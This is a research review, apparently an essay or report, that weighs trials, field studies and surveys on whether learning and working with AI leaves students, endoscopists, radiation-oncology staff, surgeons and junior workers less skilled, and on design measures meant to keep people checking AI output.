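AI does not always reduce what people learn. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), which Fan describes, 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had previously had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain is about as large as the loss in the second fraction experiment.

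*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports another trial, in which 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with no help. They rose slightly more with ChatGPT's help than with the tutors', but the difference was not statistically significant.

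This result differs from the one in Turkey partly because the comparison groups differed. People who get stuck and have no help may learn almost nothing, so nearly any explanation they receive will seem effective by comparison. The Turkish students without AI had notes and a textbook, and had just watched a teacher solve an example. To predict how AI will affect a particular trainee, one needs to know what the trainee would use instead.

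Other trials that Fan reviews had mixed results. In a trial of 117 people, Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

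Fan thinks the results depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when it was gone. That fits the results from Turkey and the theory that effortful practice produces durable learning. But Fan notes that researchers have randomly assigned only the kind of help people get, never how much of the thinking they do. A person can read hints passively or study a complete answer to see how it works. In the fraction experiment, people who had a chatbot but didn't use it outscored people who had none, which shows how much self-selection can distort such comparisons.

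### Lower ability or lower effort

People may do badly on an unaided test because they know less or because they don't try as hard. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants were paid the same however many problems they solved. In all three experiments, about half of the gap in problems solved came from a difference in how many problems people skipped. The rest came from wrong answers, some of which could also have been careless.

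Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task ought to take. After seeing a chatbot solve a fraction problem in seconds, a person may find it tedious to work one out on paper. They also suggest that people who never work through a difficulty don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up sooner. The experiments did not test either of these after-the-fact explanations. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of effort, since people skip problems they can't do.

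Losing the chatbot may itself have disrupted people's work. The instructions had said that it would be unavailable for some problems, but it disappeared without further warning. In the second and third experiments, the group without AI also had a sidebar of worked examples or reading tips, which was removed at the same point. This made the interruption more equal, although losing a few tips matters much less than losing a chatbot that could answer every problem.

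The Turkish trial is better evidence of lower ability because the exam counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to try. Those who had practised with the chatbot that gave answers still did worse.

Testing people later would help separate the two explanations. Annoyance at losing a tool should fade within a day or so, but people will still lack knowledge they never gained. Barcaui tested people 45 days after they studied, too late for annoyance to explain the deficit he found. Testing immediately could also understate AI's harm, because the harm from easy practice may appear only later, as it did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment on rereading.

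### Losing a skill and failing to learn one

These trials differ in how much people already knew, which affects what a low score means.

| Trial | Had people learned the skill before? | Time available with AI | Effect on unaided score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction experiment | Yes, at school | Under 15 minutes | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Yes, at school | Under 15 minutes | −0.42 |
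| Shen and Tamkin | No | Up to 35 minutes | −0.74 |
| Bastani and colleagues, answer-giving AI | Recently taught, still practising | Part of four 90-minute sessions | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided AI | Recently taught, still practising | Part of four 90-minute sessions | −0.01 |
| Wiles and colleagues | Mostly not | Up to three hours | No clear difference |

The fraction experiments could be read as evidence of deskilling, since the participants were adults who had once learned fractions. In the second experiment, the share of problems solved also fell by 11 percentage points from start to end among people who mainly took answers from the chatbot, while it rose by 1 point among people without AI.

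But the problems at the end were harder. The three at the start each took one step, while two of the three at the end took two or three. People without AI had also done 11 practice problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the final problems was identical to one they had practised. Most adults rarely work with fractions, so this practice probably refreshed their skills. The people who copied answers may have missed that refresher without losing any skill they had at the start.

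An experiment lasting 15 minutes can't show whether months of using AI would make professionals such as doctors less skilled. A doctor who misses 15 minutes of practice can make it up the next day.

The trials are better evidence about learning. The programmers were new to Trio, and those who used AI learned less about it than those who did not. The Turkish students had seen their topics before but had not mastered them, and AI that gave them answers set them back a little. Both results fit the claim that people learn less when AI does the work for them during practice.

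However, never-skilling is a claim about years of training. An engineer who scores 50% on a quiz after half an hour with Trio may learn the rest the next week, when a program breaks and needs fixing. If the AI fixes that program too, the engineer may never learn it. The experiments end too early to show which outcome is more common.

None of these trials tested medical students or residents, so they do not fill the gap that Ke and colleagues acknowledged in their argument about never-skilling. The results from schools and software give some reason to worry about a student who asks an AI for the diagnosis before thinking about the case. But medical students also take exams without AI and answer supervisors' questions, and either could expose a gap in their knowledge before they qualify. The engineers had neither during their half-hour with Trio. They did have error messages, which a trainee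 who accepts a wrong diagnosis will not get.

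## Field studies of students and trainees who learn with AI

Studies of real learners can follow them for much longer than the experiments did, because courses last months and medical training lasts years. But researchers control less of what happens, and in some studies it isn't clear whether learners took the final test without AI.

### Endoscopists who trained with the software

The clearest evidence against never-skilling comes from a single centre in Poland. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three who had trained without it. Each had completed training by performing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed after training, all without AI.

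| Result without AI | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate (ADR) | 35.5% | 30.3% | 0.6% |
| Patients with a sessile lesion (a growth without a stalk) | 12.5% | 7.1% | 0.6% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% | 27% |
| Colonoscopies that reached the far end of the bowel | 96.3% | 94.8% | 0% |
| Median withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | 38.2% |

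In a study published in June 2025, doctors who had trained with software that points out polyps did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. They should have done worse if the software had stopped them from learning to find polyps. The study came out eleven months before the Nature Medicine article that set out the case for never-skilling.

But six doctors is a very small sample, and the confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, reflects the 6,000 patients without accounting for differences in skill between doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If newly trained doctors' true ADRs have a standard deviation of 5 points, two groups of three would differ by at least 5.3 points about one time in five, even if the software had no effect on their skill.

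The doctors also weren't randomly assigned to their training. They had several mentors, and trainees whose mentors find many adenomas tend to find more themselves. The researchers had no detection rates from the training period, so they couldn't check whether the AI-trained doctors were already ahead in their first few weeks.

The longer withdrawal time suggests that the AI-trained doctors searched more carefully, but the researchers had to estimate more than a third of the times statistically. They also defined withdrawal time as the time from reaching the far end of the bowel to the end of the examination. If that included removing polyps, finding more polyps could explain part of the extra minute.

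If a difference of this size is real, it matters because it might last. In the research on trainees' ADRs, trainees with low rates seldom improved after training. Doctors may keep the search habits, good or bad, that they form in their first few hundred colonoscopies.

### What an alert leaves for the trainee to do

Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts got the trainees into the habit of examining the bowel lining closely. They even suggest that false alarms helped, because trainees had to check each one.

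This is plausible because CADe does much less of the work than a chatbot that gives a finished answer. CADe draws a box around a patch of tissue, and the trainee has to decide whether the patch is a polyp. If the trainee removes it, the laboratory reports what it was. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the trainee still has to steer the instrument and look behind the folds. In the experiment with the Trio library, by contrast, programmers who had AI write or debug their code did not practise the skills that the quiz tested.

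An alert could still do harm if trainees waited for the box to appear instead of searching for polyps themselves. The inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with CADe but lost the gain when the researchers removed it, which suggests that the software helped them without teaching them much. But they had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they first used it, whereas the Polish trainees had it during their initial training. Neither study found that CADe left less experienced doctors worse off.

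Alerts also give one-sided feedback, because trainees learn about false alarms but not about polyps that both they and the software miss. They could become good at seeing the polyps that CADe marks but remain poor at seeing the ones it misses, which would be a form of mis-skilling. The Polish study counted all adenomas together, so it can't rule this out.

### Trainees tested with the AI switched on

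Much of the other evidence on trainee endoscopists concerns how they perform while using AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. In four of the trials, the doctors were still in training. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma was 17% higher with computer-aided detection (CADe) than without it (95% confidence interval 7% to 29%), but doctors found advanced adenomas about equally often with and without CADe.

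These trials show that the software helps beginners while it is on. Altal and colleagues say the results don't establish that training with CADe produces more competent independent doctors. In the Turkish school trial, the students who did best in practice with AI gained nothing from it on the exam, and the same could be true of doctors who train with CADe.

The experiments on radiology residents described earlier have the same limitation, because the residents had the AI's suggestions in front of them.

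### Four trials of AI in courses

Trials in schools and universities involve far more learners. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers used a guided version of the company's Gemini chatbot in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, a tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, in remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee over two school years. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some instructors at the University of Maryland a chatbot that drew on their course materials. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own ways of using AI.

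| Trial | Learners | Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Was the test free of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classes | Mathematics test by an outside firm | +0.26 | Almost certainly |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Struggling students in 18 middle schools | District's regular mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | Almost certainly |
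| Liu, Sweet and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 students with 30 instructors | Final course grades | −0.29 to −0.37 | Not necessarily |
| *Instructor-designed AI* | University classes | Mostly supervised pen-and-paper exams | +0.32 | Yes |

In both trials, the gains were very probably in what students could do without AI. In Sierra Leone, classes with and without Gemini took the same test, and the researchers had told teachers not to use the chatbot outside the chosen lessons. In Tennessee, students with and without Khanmigo all took the district's test, which is separate from the practice website that includes Khanmigo.

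### Sierra Leone: a gain over weak progress

The students with Gemini started the term 0.17 standard deviations behind the others and finished 0.22 ahead. That lead was not statistically significant, but adjusting for starting scores raised it to 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). The adjusted figure is the better estimate, though the true effect could be very small.

The gain came entirely from the eighth grade, where the effect was about +0.35. In the seventh grade the effect was −0.08, although with only 16 classes that is weak evidence of harm. Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most.

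Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical year adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. In the classes without Gemini, average scores barely changed over the term. The trial therefore shows that lessons with guided AI can beat lessons in which students were making little measurable progress, a much weaker alternative than the one a medical resident has with an attentive supervisor.

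Ghahramani attributes the success partly to Gemini leaving the thinking to students. Only 2% of Gemini's messages contained direct solutions, while 76% contained guiding questions. This fits the theory that learners benefit when they do the work themselves. But Google couldn't link conversations to test scores because students shared devices. Teachers had also planned these lessons around clear objectives, pair work and class discussion, any of which might have helped without AI.

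### Tennessee: a tutor that few students consulted

In Tennessee, nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. Students usually didn't ask it for help when they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and many of the rest were one- or two-word answers.

The students assigned to the programme practised about 30 minutes more per week on Khan Academy, the website that includes the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were similar to what would be expected, based on other research, from the same practice without AI. Many students in the comparison group also used mathematics software, so the trial compares two packages and does not isolate the tutor's effect.

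Giving students an AI tutor for two years did not make them worse at mathematics, which is reassuring. But the students seldom used the tutor, so the result provides little evidence on whether regular use leads to dependence.

### Maryland: lower grades with hardly any use

The Maryland result looks like the strongest evidence of harm. Final grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower across all courses when instructors had the chatbot, and 0.37 lower when comparing only sections of the same course. Students also participated less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

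However, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the chatbot. About 40% of those had just one session. If the chatbot harmed only the students who used it, each user would have to lose about 1.9 standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.29. That would move an average student to about the bottom 3% of the class, often after a single session.

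Something else probably lowered the grades. Instructors who had the chatbot may have changed how they taught, or talked about AI in a way that encouraged students to use other chatbots. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance, because the researchers randomly assigned 30 instructors rather than individual students, and a few strict graders in one group could noticeably lower its grades. Online participation also dropped sharply in classes where most students never used the chatbot, which suggests that the courses differed in other ways.

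The trial also did little to test guided AI. Only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot set to guide students toward an answer. By default it gave direct answers, and about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. AI that gives direct answers harmed learning in the Turkish trial, but so few Maryland students used it that their grades are weak evidence of its effect.

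### Grades and supervised exams

Course grades would be a poor measure of learning even if more students had used the chatbot, because students can raise their grades by having AI do graded homework without learning anything. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) cites a study of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university. In courses graded mainly on take-home work, the availability of AI raised grades by an estimated 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. The paper also cites a study that found the share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points.

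The trial across 19 universities avoids this problem by using assessments that students couldn't complete with AI. The researchers measured how each class's results changed from its historical results, then compared classes with and without the new uses of AI. Learning improved by 0.32 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. This is better evidence of how AI affects what university students know than the Maryland grades are, though a good end-of-course exam result doesn't show how much students will remember in their first job.

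Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which Harvard undergraduates had one physics lesson in a well-designed, active classroom and another with an AI tutor built for the course. Students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, which is impressive because the comparison was with good teaching. But the test came immediately after the lesson, and an early test can overstate the benefits of an easy way of learning, as it did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment on rereading.

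### Planned use and optional use

AI seems to have helped most where teachers built it into the course. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around it, and classes averaged about 15 hours of use. In Tennessee and Maryland, students could ignore it and mostly did. But the trials differ in too many other ways to prove that building AI into the course made the difference.

Age and prior knowledge may also matter. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the Maryland trial with a study that found tentative evidence that a little AI-powered practice might help struggling middle school students.

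Workplace trainees may use AI quite differently from these students. A junior doctor or programmer is under pressure to finish the work and can usually choose a chatbot that gives the answer at once. Gains from a guided tutor in a planned lesson show that people can learn with AI without becoming less able to work alone, but they don't show that such a trainee will learn.

### Learning to catch the AI's mistakes

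These studies measure whether people can do a task, which is only part of what checking requires. Someone who can solve a problem alone may still accept a wrong answer from an AI, as many students did in the conversation experiments. A trainee could therefore do well on an unaided exam and still supervise AI poorly.

The opposite is also possible, because the AI-trained endoscopists had to judge alerts throughout their training, including many false ones. Doctors who train without AI keep practising the task itself but get no practice at judging the tool, so the AI-trained endoscopists may be better at rejecting a false alert, whatever their ADR.

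No long-run study appears to have tested whether people who trained with AI can catch its errors. The Polish study followed doctors into independent practice but tested them only with the software off. Researchers could extend it by showing both groups recorded colonoscopies in which CADe marks some harmless tissue and fails to mark some polyps. Doctors who had learned to rely on CADe's boxes would miss more of the unmarked polyps. If they missed just as many in the same recordings without boxes, the problem would be poor recognition of polyps rather than deference to the software.

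A stronger study would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without CADe for their whole training. If doctors' true ADRs have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier example, researchers would need about 16 doctors in each group, each doing 1,000 unaided colonoscopies, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.3 points between the groups. One US trial in the review by Altal and colleagues had 16 trainees in total, so several hospitals would have to take part. The study would take years, and by the end the doctors might be supervising newer software that makes different mistakes from the version they trained with.

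## What professionals report and what observers see at work

Few professions keep records that would let researchers calculate a measure like the adenoma detection rate. In most jobs, the evidence is what people say about their own use of AI and what researchers see when they watch them work. This evidence can reveal things that computer logs leave out, such as why someone accepted an answer without checking it. But people can overestimate or underestimate their own skill.

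### Confidence and critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported whether they had thought critically during each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the output.

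People reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. The table shows how the odds of reporting it varied with each rating, with the other ratings held constant.

| Difference between tasks or people | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| One point more confidence in the AI | Halved |
| One point more confidence in doing the task alone | 30% higher |
| One point more confidence in evaluating the output | 36% higher |
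| One standard deviation more inclined to reflect on work in general | 68% higher |

Suppose someone reports thinking critically on 60% of a certain kind of task. That share would be about 43% if their confidence in the AI were one point higher, and about 66% if their confidence in their own ability to do the task were one point higher.

The cost-benefit account of checking predicts this pattern, but the survey can't show that confidence in the AI causes people to think less. Someone who has checked an AI's grammar corrections a hundred times and found them sound has good reason to be confident and to stop checking. People's general trust in AI made no significant difference once the statistical model included their confidence in AI for the task at hand, which suggests that they judge it task by task.

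In this survey, critical thinking included setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and making an email sound more personal, as well as checking outputs. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing an output with outside sources. One, a nurse, compared an AI-written leaflet for diabetic patients with the hospital's guidelines.

To explain why they had not thought critically, 83 people cited trust in the AI or reliance on it, 55 the triviality of the task and 44 a lack of time. One sales representative had a daily quota and little time to consider the results. Fifty-eight people found the output hard to inspect, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough. Eleven did not see critical thinking as their job, including a marketing worker whose colleagues verified the text later. Only the difficulty of inspecting the output has much to do with skill, so more training would not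 help the sales representative.

In 55% of the relevant examples, people also felt that evaluating information or the quality of work took less effort with AI, while in 16% they felt it took more. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that lower effort could mean that the AI helped people think or that they thought less. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether anyone's habits had changed.

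### Three surveys in six months

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) looked for change by surveying students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. Each time, they also set the same four mathematics problems, which participants could choose to solve with ChatGPT.

| | First survey (21 people) | Second survey (36) | Third survey (23) |
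|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Felt able to solve difficult problems alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Felt able to check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Answers to the four problems that were correct | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |

The surveys do not establish that daily AI use made people less able to check difficult work. The fall from 85.7% to 68.1% could easily be chance, since it represents a change from 18 of 21 people to about 15 of 22. The drop from the second survey to the third is larger, but confidence had risen before that.

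The participants also changed between surveys, as some people left and others joined. The share of students rose from 43% in the first survey to 61% in the last. The published percentages describe each group as a whole, so they don't show whether any individual lost confidence. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe the study as an exploratory pilot.

Even a real fall in confidence would not necessarily mean that ability fell, because the participants might have seen more AI errors and become more realistic. Their scores on the four problems hardly changed, but they had access to ChatGPT, so the scores don't measure unaided performance.

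On the hardest problem, which involved maximising a profit under several constraints, the share of people who thought they could prove their solution correct rose from 67% in the first survey to 80% in the third. Yet only 11 of 23 people solved it correctly in the third survey, so some of those who felt able to check their answer must have had a wrong one. (One table in the paper gives the share of correct answers as 13.0%, but the counts give 47.8%.) People's stated confidence in checking therefore depends on whether they are asked about difficult problems in general or about the answer in front of them.

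### What a fear of deskilling measures

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of US doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. The market research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients through online panels over four days in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Five trends expected to have an impact on healthcare*. With samples of this size, the gap between doctors and nurses could be due to chance.

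Wolters Kluwer sells reference software to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that clinicians need carefully vetted tools. Survey wording also affects the results. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 88% of doctors were apprehensive about losing skills to AI, but that includes anyone with even mild apprehension. In the same article, 70% of doctors were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among today's medical students and residents, and 76% of clinicians said AI improved their ability to care for patients. These answers are compatible, since a tool can improve a doctor's work today and leave the doctor less capable without it.

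People can fear deskilling without having observed any loss of skill. Patients in the Wolters Kluwer survey were almost as concerned as nurses (68%), although few patients can tell whether a clinician's unaided skill has changed. The share of doctors using AI at work at least weekly had nearly doubled in a year, from 38% to 74%, so many of those who feared deskilling had had little time to experience it.

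A self-rating, such as "I have become slower without the AI", is a judgement about one's present ability. It is stronger evidence of skill loss than "I worry that doctors will lose skills", because it describes something the speaker could have noticed. But it is still an impression, and confirming it would require comparing the speaker's unaided performance with an earlier baseline.

People can miss a real decline in their skills because their assisted work still looks good, as the accountants did until their software was gone. Those who notice one change may still miss another. A doctor might notice that they write letters more slowly but not that they have become worse at spotting a rare disease, because a missed diagnosis is often less obvious.

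Professionals may also wrongly believe that AI has weakened their skills. A doctor who has read about deskilling may blame AI for lapses that tiredness or age would have caused anyway. Someone may lose confidence in their judgement after seeing an AI do better, even if their judgement is as good as ever. A survey cannot separate these cases, but researchers could ask people to predict their score on an unaided test and then give them the test.

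### A year in radiation oncology

For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year in a five-site North American hospital system where staff had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The AI generated a draft plan, which staff reviewed and adjusted.

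The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff talked through their thinking as they worked.

By the hospital's own measures, the AI made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some experts reported changes in their own judgement. "My intuition is rusting," said a senior oncologist, who used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan but now did so less often. A physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, even when they weren't perfect. One specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. Slowing down could fix that, but it would not help someone to whom every plan looks right.

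The researchers also saw that one dosimetrist, who had normally drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. That removed a useful check, since the alternatives had given her something to compare the AI's plan with. However, plan quality stayed acceptable and no errors occurred, so stopping early may have been a reasonable way to save time. It is similarly unclear whether programmers who turn on auto-approve are checking too little or reasonably saving time.

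Staff relaxed more on some cases than on others. Even sceptics thought it sensible to move faster on simple tumours with standard treatments. A senior oncologist ignored the AI's plan on a case with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure even on complex cases, which suggests that they did not yet have the experience to know when to distrust the AI.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. They managed it, but it took longer than it used to and they felt uncomfortable.

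Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is too strong. They describe the exercise as informal and give no times for it or for comparable plans made before the AI arrived. Dosimetrists also don't normally plan treatments in a workshop with researchers watching. The exercise does make the dosimetrists' accounts more believable, because they struggled when they tried the task rather than only guessing that they would.

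The workshops may have influenced what people reported. Participants drew cartoons of their changing relationship with the AI and discussed their worries together. After one oncologist warned about losing clinical instincts, others recalled near misses that they had never connected with a loss of skill. They may have recognised a real problem or reinterpreted ordinary mistakes. The paper's quotation labels are also unreliable, since it lists only 12 physicists but quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14.

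There is some evidence that staff were still catching errors. Partway through the year, the researchers added a feature that showed what colleagues had decided on earlier cases and why. One oncologist later said that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed. Nobody knows how many violations both the team and the AI missed, or whether the team would have caught more a year earlier.

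### Surgeons who no longer needed a trainee

The radiation specialists had years of manual practice, but Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, observed trainees who were losing the chance to practise at all. According to the account quoted in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he watched 94 operations lasting 478 hours in total. The resulting paper, *Shadow Learning* (2018; in print in Administrative Science Quarterly, 2019), compares traditional and robotic surgery at five hospitals and draws on interviews from 13 more.

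Open surgery usually needs four hands, so the senior surgeon needs a trainee. The trainee starts with easy steps, such as the final stitches, and moves on to harder ones under supervision. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls all of the robot's arms alone from a console, so the trainee is optional. Letting a trainee operate also makes the procedure slower and riskier.

*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a senior trainee who leads much of an open prostate operation. Six months later, in a four-hour robotic version of the operation, the same trainee would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes. Residents in robotic surgery get "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane said in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). The practice was also worse, because the senior surgeon often took back control by tapping a screen.

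Only a minority of trainees became competent. Beane put the figure at roughly one in five at top institutions, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. The successful ones relied on three practices that broke with the norms of their training:

- They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training.
- They spent long hours on simulators and watching recorded operations.
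- They found opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

Some trainees got such opportunities by working under senior surgeons who were not very good with the robot. Those surgeons were more willing to let a trainee from a stronger department operate, and less able to notice when the trainee did something badly. Hospitals did not forbid or punish these practices, but patients presumably bore some of the risk. The practices also produced too few surgeons, and those they did produce were narrowly specialised.

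A surgeon controlled the robot's movements in these hospitals, so the robot was not AI, and the study provides no evidence about whether people stop thinking when a machine gives them answers. It does show that motivated trainees can fail to learn because a new tool lets an expert finish the job without them. This is also never-skilling, but it happened differently in the school and programming experiments, where learners were given the task and let AI do it. A chatbot that gives hints would not have helped the surgical trainees, because they needed time at the controls.

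Beane did not randomly assign trainees to the unofficial practices, so those who used them may have been more talented or determined to begin with. But the finding that trainees were short of practice does not depend on comparing those who used them with those who didn't, because Beane saw the shortage directly in the operating theatre.

### Junior work that moves to software or to seniors

Office workers can lose practice in a similar way without losing their jobs. Beane describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank where software helped value companies for mergers. Junior analysts pulled raw reports from the software and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them alone. This saved the partners time and kept the juniors away from work in which mistakes were expensive, but it also kept the juniors from learning how to value a company.

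One group ignored the new arrangement, and its juniors and partners did the analysis together. The work took longer and contained some mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. By doing the analysis themselves, they also discovered that the bank's software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars, which an analyst who only fetched the reports might never have noticed.

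Juniors lose even more practice when firms don't hire them at all. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, a large US payroll company. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini, found that junior employment also fell at US firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not. The fall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

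The decline has possible causes other than AI. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before the decline began, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A US tax change that year also made software development more expensive for many firms. The timing also weakens the AI explanation, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and firms would have needed time to reorganise work around it.

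Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed some of these objections. They compared workers within the same firm, so a general hiring freeze can't explain the result, and they found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms. But the within-firm comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that firms short of money cut junior posts first, because juniors take time to train and firms benefit from their work later. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring.

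By contrast, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI. That result mainly concerns people who already had jobs, so it is weaker evidence about people seeking their first job. All three studies rely on data from 2025 or earlier, when AI could do less of a junior employee's work than it can now.

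Even if AI did cause the fall in hiring, employment figures don't measure skill. Suppose a profession normally takes on 100 trainees a year. If firms hire only 50 but train them all well, the profession gains 50 experts who can check an AI's work as well as their predecessors could. If firms still hire 100 but only one in five gets enough practice, as in Beane's estimate for robotic surgery, the profession gains 20 experts and 80 people who hold the same qualification without the skill. Only the first change would appear in the hiring figures. The apprenticeship models also suggest that even trainees who keep their jobs may learn from less skilled mentors.

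## Measures tested to keep people checking and learning

Hospitals, regulators and software designers have proposed many ways to keep people checking AI output and protect their skills. Researchers have tested some of these in randomised trials, but others are based on expert opinion or experience in another field.

| Measure | What it should protect | Main support | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
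| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Checking | Randomised trials, mixed results | Online volunteers, physicians |
| Warnings about doubtful outputs | Checking | A randomised trial | Physicians |
| Planted errors | Checking | Routine use at airports | Baggage screeners |
| Scheduled work without AI | Existing skill | Advice to airlines | None |
| Feedback on a learner's own AI use | Learning | A randomised trial | Online volunteers |
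| Structured supervision (DEFT-AI) | Learning | Expert proposal | None |
| European endoscopy curriculum | Checking and learning | Expert vote | None |
| Exercises in finding AI errors | Checking and learning | Expert proposal, a pilot | Medical students |

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Psychologists call designs that interrupt a quick judgement "cognitive forcing functions". Clinicians used them before AI, in forms such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

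*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online volunteers. The volunteers saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, volunteers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

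| Volunteers who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs helped people catch the AI's errors, but people with no AI still did far better on the same meals. Results did not differ significantly between the designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

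People caught more of the AI's errors with the forcing designs, but their overall accuracy barely rose, which suggests that they also rejected more good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. At those rates, forcing designs would raise accuracy only if the AI erred more than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the five-point loss could be due to chance. But if the loss is real, these designs become less worthwhile as AI improves.

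People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted or liked their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user ratings could easily pick a less effective one.

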